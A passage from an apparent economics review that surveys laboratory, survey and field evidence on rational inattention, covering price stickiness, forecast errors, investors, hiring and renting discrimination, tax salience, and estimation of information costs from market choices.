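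An experiment could separate the two readings by presenting the same facts in a different form. One group of subjects would see screens with 41 to 60 red balls, at several prizes and priors. A second group would make the same decisions using written reports instead of seeing the balls. They could order reports on any yes-or-no question about the number of red balls and choose how reliable each report would be. The answer would be hidden in the text so that nobody could skip to it. The experimenter would make each report's length proportional to the number of bits it carried. For two equally likely answers, a report would be 12 words long if it was right 70% of the time, 53 words if it was right 90% of the time, and 100 words if it was always right.

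The second group could ask directly whether more than 50 balls were red, so their accuracy should not depend on how close the number was to 50. If it did, they would not be asking the useful question even though they could. It would be more important to compare each group's accuracy across prizes. If the second group's accuracy rose with the prize as fast as Shannon's formula predicts, but the first group's did not, the display would explain the formula's failure. If both groups responded equally weakly, the effort of attention would rise faster than the number of bits even when people could choose any report, and the defence would fail.

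## Evidence from prices, forecasts, investors and employers

Outside the laboratory, economists cannot choose the states of the world, and they rarely know what people believed when they acted. They have to infer attention from what firms charged, what forecasters predicted and which links employers opened. Much of this work concerns the puzzle that Sims started from, which is that the general price level responds slowly to monetary policy even though half of American consumer prices outside housing last less than 3.7 months and the average change is about 10%.

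### Firms that watch their own conditions

In *Optimal Sticky Prices Under Rational Inattention*, Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2009) set out to explain why firms change their prices often but the price level responds slowly to monetary policy. The usual theories of slow prices had trouble explaining both facts. In the Calvo model, a firm can change its price only at random times. According to an early draft of the paper, economists who fitted this model to aggregate data found that firms would have to wait five or six quarters between changes, much longer than real firms wait. In a menu-cost model, a firm can change its price whenever it pays a cost, so frequent changes are possible. But when Mikhail Golosov and Robert Lucas matched such a model to price data, the price level followed monetary policy quickly, because a firm that pays the cost takes account of all the news, including news about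 money.

In Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's model, firms can change prices at no cost but have a limited capacity to learn, which each firm divides between its own conditions, such as its costs, and the state of the economy. They estimated the volatility of total spending from American data for 1959 to 2004. They also calculated how volatile firms' own conditions would have to be for price changes to average 9.7%, as they do in the data when sales are excluded. The required volatility was almost twelve times that of total spending.

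With a capacity of 3 bits a quarter, firms give 96% of their attention to their own conditions and 4% to the economy. That 4% is 0.12 bits, and a firm that learns 0.12 bits a quarter about a random walk closes only 15% of the remaining gap between its estimate and the true value each quarter. Firms' neglect of the economy reinforces itself. If other firms hardly respond to a rise in spending, the best price for any one firm hardly changes, so it has less reason to track the economy. If all the others responded fully, a firm would give the economy about three times as much attention.

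| Capacity, bits per quarter | How long a change in spending affects output | Profit lost through pricing mistakes, % of output |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 quarters | 0.20 |
| 4 | about 8 quarters | 0.08 |
| 5 | about 5 quarters | 0.04 |

The change in spending also lasts twenty quarters in the calibration, so in the first row money affects output for that whole time. Small mistakes by individual firms can therefore add up to large effects on the economy.

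The model's weak point is its capacity of 3 bits, for which Maćkowiak and Wiederholt have no independent evidence. They chose the figure because it keeps firms close to their best prices. They argue that measurements of human capacity are not a useful guide to the firms' capacity, since each firm in the model only has to set one price and follow one variable of its own. That is reasonable, but the most important result, how long money affects output, still depends on a number that nobody has measured.

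In the calibration, information at 3 bits is worth 0.27% of output per bit at the margin, so a firm that produces $1 million worth of goods a quarter acts as if λ were about $3,900 per nat. That is over a hundred times Dean and Neligh's estimate of $29 for students looking at coloured balls. Managers may not find thinking any more costly than students do, because learning one bit about the best price may take a great deal of reading. Economists therefore cannot apply a λ estimated in one setting to another.

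A calibration of this kind shows only that costly attention could make prices adjust slowly, and it doesn't rule out other frictions. Prices in the model change every quarter, whereas real prices often stay fixed for longer, and Maćkowiak and Wiederholt suggest that inattention and menu costs may both contribute. They cite a study of a large American manufacturer that spent 1.2% of its revenue on adjusting prices. Managers' time and thought cost the company much more than physically changing the prices.

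### Prices by sector

If firms choose what to watch, their prices should respond faster to some kinds of news than to others. In *Sectoral price data and models of price setting*, Maćkowiak, Moench and Wiederholt (2009) tested this by splitting price changes in American sectors into a part common to all sectors and a part specific to each. In the median sector, prices completed their long-run response to a sector-specific shock in the month it occurred. Prices responded more slowly to economy-wide shocks.

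The Calvo model and the sticky-information theory of Gregory Mankiw and Ricardo Reis can match this only under extreme assumptions about how the best price moves. In the sticky-information theory, people update only occasionally but learn everything when they do. In both models, a firm reacts to all kinds of news with the same delay. Another version of the paper adds that sectors differed little in how fast they responded to their own shocks, whereas the Calvo model predicts large differences.

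Maćkowiak and colleagues also report that, in the study, prices in sectors with larger sector-specific shocks responded faster to those shocks and more slowly to economy-wide ones. The faster response would also follow if firms had signals with a fixed amount of noise, since the same noise matters less when there is more movement to detect, but the slower response to economy-wide shocks would not.

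The second result does not follow from a constant λ either. If a firm follows the economy and its own conditions separately and every bit costs the same, its own conditions don't affect how closely it watches the economy. They do if its capacity is fixed or if each additional bit costs more than the last. In Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's model, if a firm has 3 bits to divide and its competitors respond fully to the economy, halving the volatility of the firm's own conditions would raise its attention to the economy from about 0.32 to 0.57 bits a quarter.

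Swiss data, by contrast, favour sticky prices over rational inattention. Kaufmann and Lein (2013), in *Sticky prices or rational inattention*, studied 147 product groups from 1978 to 2008. As in the United States, most prices absorbed a sector-specific shock within two quarters, while economy-wide shocks took about three years. But sectors with more volatile sector-specific conditions responded faster to economy-wide shocks (a correlation of 0.39), not more slowly as rational inattention would predict. Sectors that changed their prices more often also responded faster (0.36). Since these are largely the same sectors, Kaufmann and Lein used regressions to separate the two influences. The frequency of price changes explained a substantial part of the differences in speed, and volatility explained little.

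They attribute the disagreement with the American study partly to its exclusion of outliers and partly to its different statistical method, and they see no clear reason to prefer either method. The frequency of price changes mattered under both. But one of their results fits theories of attention better. The speed of response to sector-specific shocks was almost unrelated to how often a sector changed its prices (a correlation of 0.05) and rose somewhat with the size of those shocks (0.26).

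Boivin, Giannoni and Mihov also used American data in *Sticky Prices and Monetary Policy* and concluded that volatile prices in individual sectors are not necessarily evidence against sticky prices. Carlos Carvalho and Jae Won Lee later built a sticky-price model that comes close to matching the observed responses by changing how firms within a sector react to one another's prices. The sectoral data therefore count against simple versions of sticky information, but they are not enough to choose between inattention and sticky prices, and they provide no support for Shannon's measure in particular.

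### Forecast errors

Surveys of forecasts give more direct evidence, because they record beliefs. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, a working paper that they published in revised form in 2015, compared the errors in average forecasts with the latest revisions to those forecasts:

actual inflation − average forecast = c + β·(change in the average forecast since last quarter)

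If everyone used all available information, β would be zero, because nobody could improve a forecast just by looking at how it had changed. For American professional forecasters from 1969 to 2010, β was 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50. Ignoring the constant c, this means that when the average forecast rises from 2% to 2.5%, inflation turns out to be 3.1% on average. The forecasters move in the right direction, but less than half as far as they should.

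Two theories lead to this equation. With sticky information, a share s of forecasters learn nothing new in a given quarter, and β equals s/(1 − s). The estimate implies that s is 0.55, so forecasters update every six to seven months on average. With noisy information, everyone updates constantly but gives new information a weight of only G because it is unreliable, and β equals (1 − G)/G. The estimate implies that G is 0.45. Rational inattention is a noisy-information theory in which people choose the noise in the information they receive.

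Coibion and Gorodnichenko separated the two theories by looking at forecasts of other variables. Forecasters who update everything at once should be equally slow about all variables, whereas noise should slow them more for some than for others. They found that slowness varies, and that a variable's persistence and noise account for 20% to 30% of the variation across countries and variables. The literal reading of sticky information is also hard to reconcile with a study they cite, in which European forecasters changed their forecasts in about three of every four quarters.

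The equation has a third explanation, which has nothing to do with information. A professional forecaster who wants to tell clients a consistent story will deliberately revise too little. But roughly the same pattern appears in the expectations of consumers, who have no clients, and in those implied by financial markets.

Overreaction is a more serious rival explanation. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017), in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that average forecasts move too little while individual forecasters typically move too far. Both can happen at once. For example, each forecaster might see a noisy private signal that deserves a weight of 0.5 but give it a weight of 0.6. The average forecast then moves only 60% of the way to the true value, because the noise cancels out across forecasters, so β is positive (0.67). But each forecast has moved a fifth further than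 the forecaster's own signal justifies, so forecasters who revise upwards will on average forecast too high.

Rational inattention can explain why average forecasts adjust slowly, but not why individual forecasters make predictable errors, because people in the theory give their own signals the right weight. To account for those errors, Bordalo and colleagues add diagnostic expectations, a tendency to overestimate the likelihood of outcomes that recent news has made more likely. The evidence on individuals is disputed. Jeff Fuhrer of the Boston Fed examined individual answers in two surveys of professional forecasters and one of consumers, and concluded that people respond too little to new information and stay too close to familiar values. *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations* shows that average forecasts move too little at first after a shock and too far later.

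| Explanation | Do prices respond faster to a firm's own shocks? | Do average forecasts move too little? | Can a forecaster's own revision predict the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu costs with full information | Not in simple versions | No | No |
| Sticky information | No | Yes | No |
| Noisy signals, fixed or chosen | Yes, if these shocks are larger | Yes | No |
| Noisy signals with overreaction | Yes, if these shocks are larger | Yes | Yes |
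| Evidence | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

The table puts fixed and chosen noise in the same row because these three tests cannot distinguish between them. To do that, a test has to show that people learn more when they have more reason to.

### Do people pay more attention when it matters more?

Coibion and Gorodnichenko's measure of slowness fell through the volatile 1970s, reached its lowest point around 1983 or 1984, and rose again as the economy became calmer. It also fell during recessions, and the slowness almost disappeared after the attacks of September 11, 2001. This pattern is consistent with rational inattention, but it does not show that people chose to pay more attention. As in the example of the manager tracking costs, people respond more in volatile times even when the noise in their information is fixed.

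Differences in incentives are better evidence. According to Maćkowiak and colleagues, a survey of managers in New Zealand found that they had more accurate views of the economy if they expected to change their prices soon, faced more competitors, or would lose more profit from a wrong price. The managers all worked in the same economy, so its volatility cannot explain these differences. The researchers also gave some managers facts about the economy, such as the central bank's inflation target. Managers who lowered their inflation forecasts as a result then cut employment and investment relative to their plans, even though the facts were already public.

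A forecasting contest in Brazil helps separate the cost of updating a forecast from the cost of making it accurate. Professional forecasters there can revise their inflation forecasts on any day, but a monthly contest counts the forecasts in place on one particular day. More forecasters update on that day, and their new forecasts are more accurate than those made on other days. If updating had only a fixed cost, as in sticky-information models, forecasters would have full information whenever they updated, and the contest could not make them more accurate. The pattern is therefore good evidence that forecasters choose how much effort to make. The model used to study the contest combines a fixed cost with an entropy cost, but another cost that rises with accuracy could produce the same pattern.

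The rise in inflation from 2021 to 2023 provided a larger test. Researchers often give a random group of people the latest inflation figure and measure how much their expectations change. A large change suggests that they did not know the figure. Michael Weber and colleagues (2025) compared such experiments in times of low and high inflation. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (Wang, 2026) summarises their results: when inflation was high, the figures changed expectations less, and more households and firms already knew them. Oliver Pfäuti estimated from survey forecasts that attention to inflation doubles once inflation passes about 4%.

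Attention to inflation therefore rose during the surge, though there is less evidence on how far it has fallen since. The cause of the rise is uncertain, because high inflation makes information about it more useful but also easier to find, as newspapers write more about it. The size of people's response to information in an experiment can also be a misleading measure of their attention. In a 2026 model by Maćkowiak and Wiederholt, a person with more at stake may respond less because they have already looked up the figure, or more because they read the researcher's information more carefully.

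### Investors

Marcin Kacperczyk, Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh and Laura Veldkamp (2016) applied the theory to mutual fund managers, who gather information for a living. A manager can study the economy and hold more shares before good news, or study individual companies and choose which shares to hold. In a recession, risks that affect all shares grow relative to risks that affect only one company, and investors demand more compensation for risk. Both changes make studying the economy more worthwhile.

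The records of actively managed American share funds are consistent with this. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe results in which funds' holdings moved more closely with later economy-wide shocks in recessions and with later company-specific shocks in booms. Fixed noise in managers' information could explain the closer link with economy-wide shocks in recessions, because those shocks are larger then and easier to detect. It is less able to explain why managers are worse at picking companies in recessions, unless news about individual companies becomes less important in absolute terms. The pattern suggests that managers shift a limited amount of attention between the two subjects, as in Sims's model with fixed capacity, though it does not show that bits are the right measure of that attention.

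Internet searches offer a more direct measure of attention. Another study in the survey used them to examine home bias, the tendency of Americans to hold far more American shares than a diversified portfolio would contain. It counted how often each country came up in search results and used statistical methods to isolate the effect of attention on investment, since people also read about countries they have already invested in. It estimated that home bias would fall significantly if every country received as much attention as the United States. Song and Stern measured companies' attention from the text of their annual reports. The share prices of attentive companies rose more when monetary policy loosened and fell less when it tightened, which suggests that attention benefits a firm.

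Private investors tend to log into their accounts less after the market falls and when it is volatile, and more when they expect a higher balance. The standard theory does not predict this. It implies that volatility makes information more useful to anyone who might trade, and that looking at the balance has no value for someone who does not intend to trade, whether the news is good or bad. Investors probably look because they enjoy good news and stay away to avoid bad news. Models with a limit on attention or a cost per bit include neither motive.

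### Employers, landlords and shoppers

Vojtěch Bartoš, Michal Bauer, Julie Chytilová and Filip Matějka (2016) observed the attention of employers and landlords in field experiments. They emailed replies to job and rental advertisements in the Czech Republic and Germany from fictitious applicants with randomly assigned names. Each job application had a link to a CV, and each reply to a landlord had a link to the applicant's personal website, so the researchers could see who clicked.

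The theory predicts that an applicant's name can either raise or lower the attention the applicant receives. The earlier example of an employer judging applicants, with λ at 0.5, can also apply to a landlord. Suppose employers expect few applicants to be suitable and landlords expect most to be acceptable, but both have lower expectations of minority applicants.

| Decision-maker and group | Share thought suitable | Bits learned per applicant | Chance that a suitable applicant succeeds |
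|---|---|---|---|
| Employer, majority | 30% | 0.35 | 70% |
| Employer, minority | 15% | 0.08 | 24% |
| Landlord, majority | 85% | 0.08 | 99% |
| Landlord, minority | 70% | 0.35 | 96% |

Employers look for reasons to accept an applicant and do not expect to find them in minority applications, while landlords look for reasons to refuse and expect minority applications to contain them. In both markets, their choice of what to read hurts minority applicants.

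The experiment confirmed the reversal. Employers were less likely to open the CV of an applicant with a minority name, while landlords opened the websites of about two-fifths of minority applicants and one-third of majority applicants. Neither a fixed habit of ignoring minorities nor a free signal of fixed quality that everyone receives can explain both results. This is some of the strongest field evidence that people direct their attention where they expect it to change a decision. The experiment recorded clicks, which show that someone looked but not how much they learned, so it supports the general idea that attention is costly but does not test Shannon's measure.

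Dmitry Taubinsky and Alex Rees-Jones (2018) measured how attention changes with the amount at stake. In their online shop, 2,998 Americans bought household goods under different sales taxes, which the displayed prices excluded. On average, shoppers reacted to ordinary taxes as if they were a quarter of their real size. When told that the tax was three times the usual rate, shoppers reacted as if it were almost half its real size.

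Attention rose, as the theory predicts, but by too little. If the harm from ignoring a tax grows with the square of the tax, tripling the tax makes the harm nine times as large. Under the formula for the manager who adjusts a price, attention should then rise from 0.25 to 0.92. A model with a cost per unit of precision gives the same figure, and so does Gabaix's sparsity model, which doesn't use entropy. The laboratory experiments with coloured balls also found that people respond too weakly to stakes. Differences between people may explain part of the shortfall, since shoppers who find taxes very hard to think about would ignore them at either rate. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones found large differences of this kind.

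Gabaix collected estimates of attention from many such studies and put them on a scale from 0, where people ignore the hidden part of a price, to 1, where they take full account of it. The average was 0.44, and attention was higher when the hidden part was larger relative to the price. Comparisons across studies mix different goods, people and methods, but the same rise appears within data on used-car auctions, where buyers notice the first digit of a car's mileage and partly ignore the rest. The average may not be typical of everyday life, since researchers tend to look for inattention where they expect to find it. These studies measure people's average response, which any theory of partial attention can match, with or without noise.

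### Estimating λ from market choices

An economist working with market data usually sees only what people chose and has to separate what they wanted from what they knew, whereas a laboratory experimenter knows both the payoffs and the prior. In the biased logit rule of rational inattention, each option y gets a bonus of λ ln P(y), where P(y) is how often people choose it overall. If one detergent has 40% of the market and another 10%, the first has an advantage of λ ln 4, or $1.39 if λ is $1 per nat. An economist who assumed that shoppers knew everything would think they valued the first detergent that much more.

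Early studies separated the effects of knowledge and tastes by finding something that changes one but not the other. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe several of these studies. Joo used supermarket displays to work out how much of the demand for large detergent packages with a higher price per unit comes from inattention. A display may draw attention to a detergent but does not change how well it washes. Brown and Jeon studied health insurance, where people can see the premium but have to work out their likely medical bills. They found that offering fewer plans, or shifting costs from medical bills to premiums, could leave customers better off. Caplin and coauthors considered a market in which buyers can see what others bought before them. In the long run, market shares match the P(y) in the formula, so an economist can observe the bonus up to the factor λ.

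These methods generally required the economist to assume a particular form for people's tastes. Wang shows how to avoid that assumption when some people are choosing between jobs or other options whose appeal they have to work out. Suppose a task is equally likely to cost a worker $1 or $3 in effort, and telling which takes some thought. If thinking is free, half of all workers accept at any wage between $1 and $3. If λ is $1 per nat, nobody accepts below $1.57, everybody accepts above $2.43, and the share who accept rises steadily in between. Costly information therefore makes people more sensitive to the wage within that narrower range.

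These choices alone do not reveal λ, because fully informed workers would behave in the same way if their effort costs were spread between $1.57 and $2.43. Wang therefore needs variation in both pay and the cost of information, such as how clearly an advertisement describes the task. Both kinds of variation must be unrelated to the part of workers' tastes that the economist cannot see.

Wang applied the method to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. The estimated cost of information was close to zero when the advertisement specified both the task and the amount of work. The table shows what the model predicts if the cost of information falls across the whole site.

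| Cost of information | Average chance of taking a task | Wage elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 2.62% | 0.287 |
| Half as high | 8.90% | 0.068 |
| Zero | 12.87% | 0.037 |

If these estimates are right, a website could attract more workers by requiring clear descriptions. But employers who write clear descriptions may also offer more pleasant tasks, in which case the estimates would include some of the appeal of the tasks in the effect of clear descriptions.

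Prior beliefs are the other difficulty. Wang assumes that workers know how tastes are distributed and are uncertain only about their own. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, show that with enough variation in the data, an economist who does not know people's prior beliefs can still recover some features of payoffs and information costs. The economist can recover the prior too, but if people differ in ways the economist cannot see, this requires assuming that the prior is not too far from the truth. Such differences are normal in market data, so most estimates of λ will depend on an assumption that people's beliefs are roughly correct.

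*An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition* (Jeong, 2025) extends estimation to competing firms. An airline deciding whether to enter a route does not know exactly what it will earn, and its profit also depends on whether a rival enters. To estimate the model, Jeong needs data on factors that affect one airline's profit but not its rival's. In American data, low-cost carriers appear to gather less precise information about profits than other airlines and to spend less on it, which fits their simpler operations.

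All three papers assume that mutual information is the right measure of information cost, so their estimates of λ cannot test that assumption. Economists could test it by estimating λ separately for small and large purchases. In the experiment with coloured balls, the λ implied by people's accuracy rose twelvefold between the smallest and the largest prize. If market data showed a similar rise, a λ estimated from tasks worth a few cents would be of little use for predicting how people choose a pension or a house.
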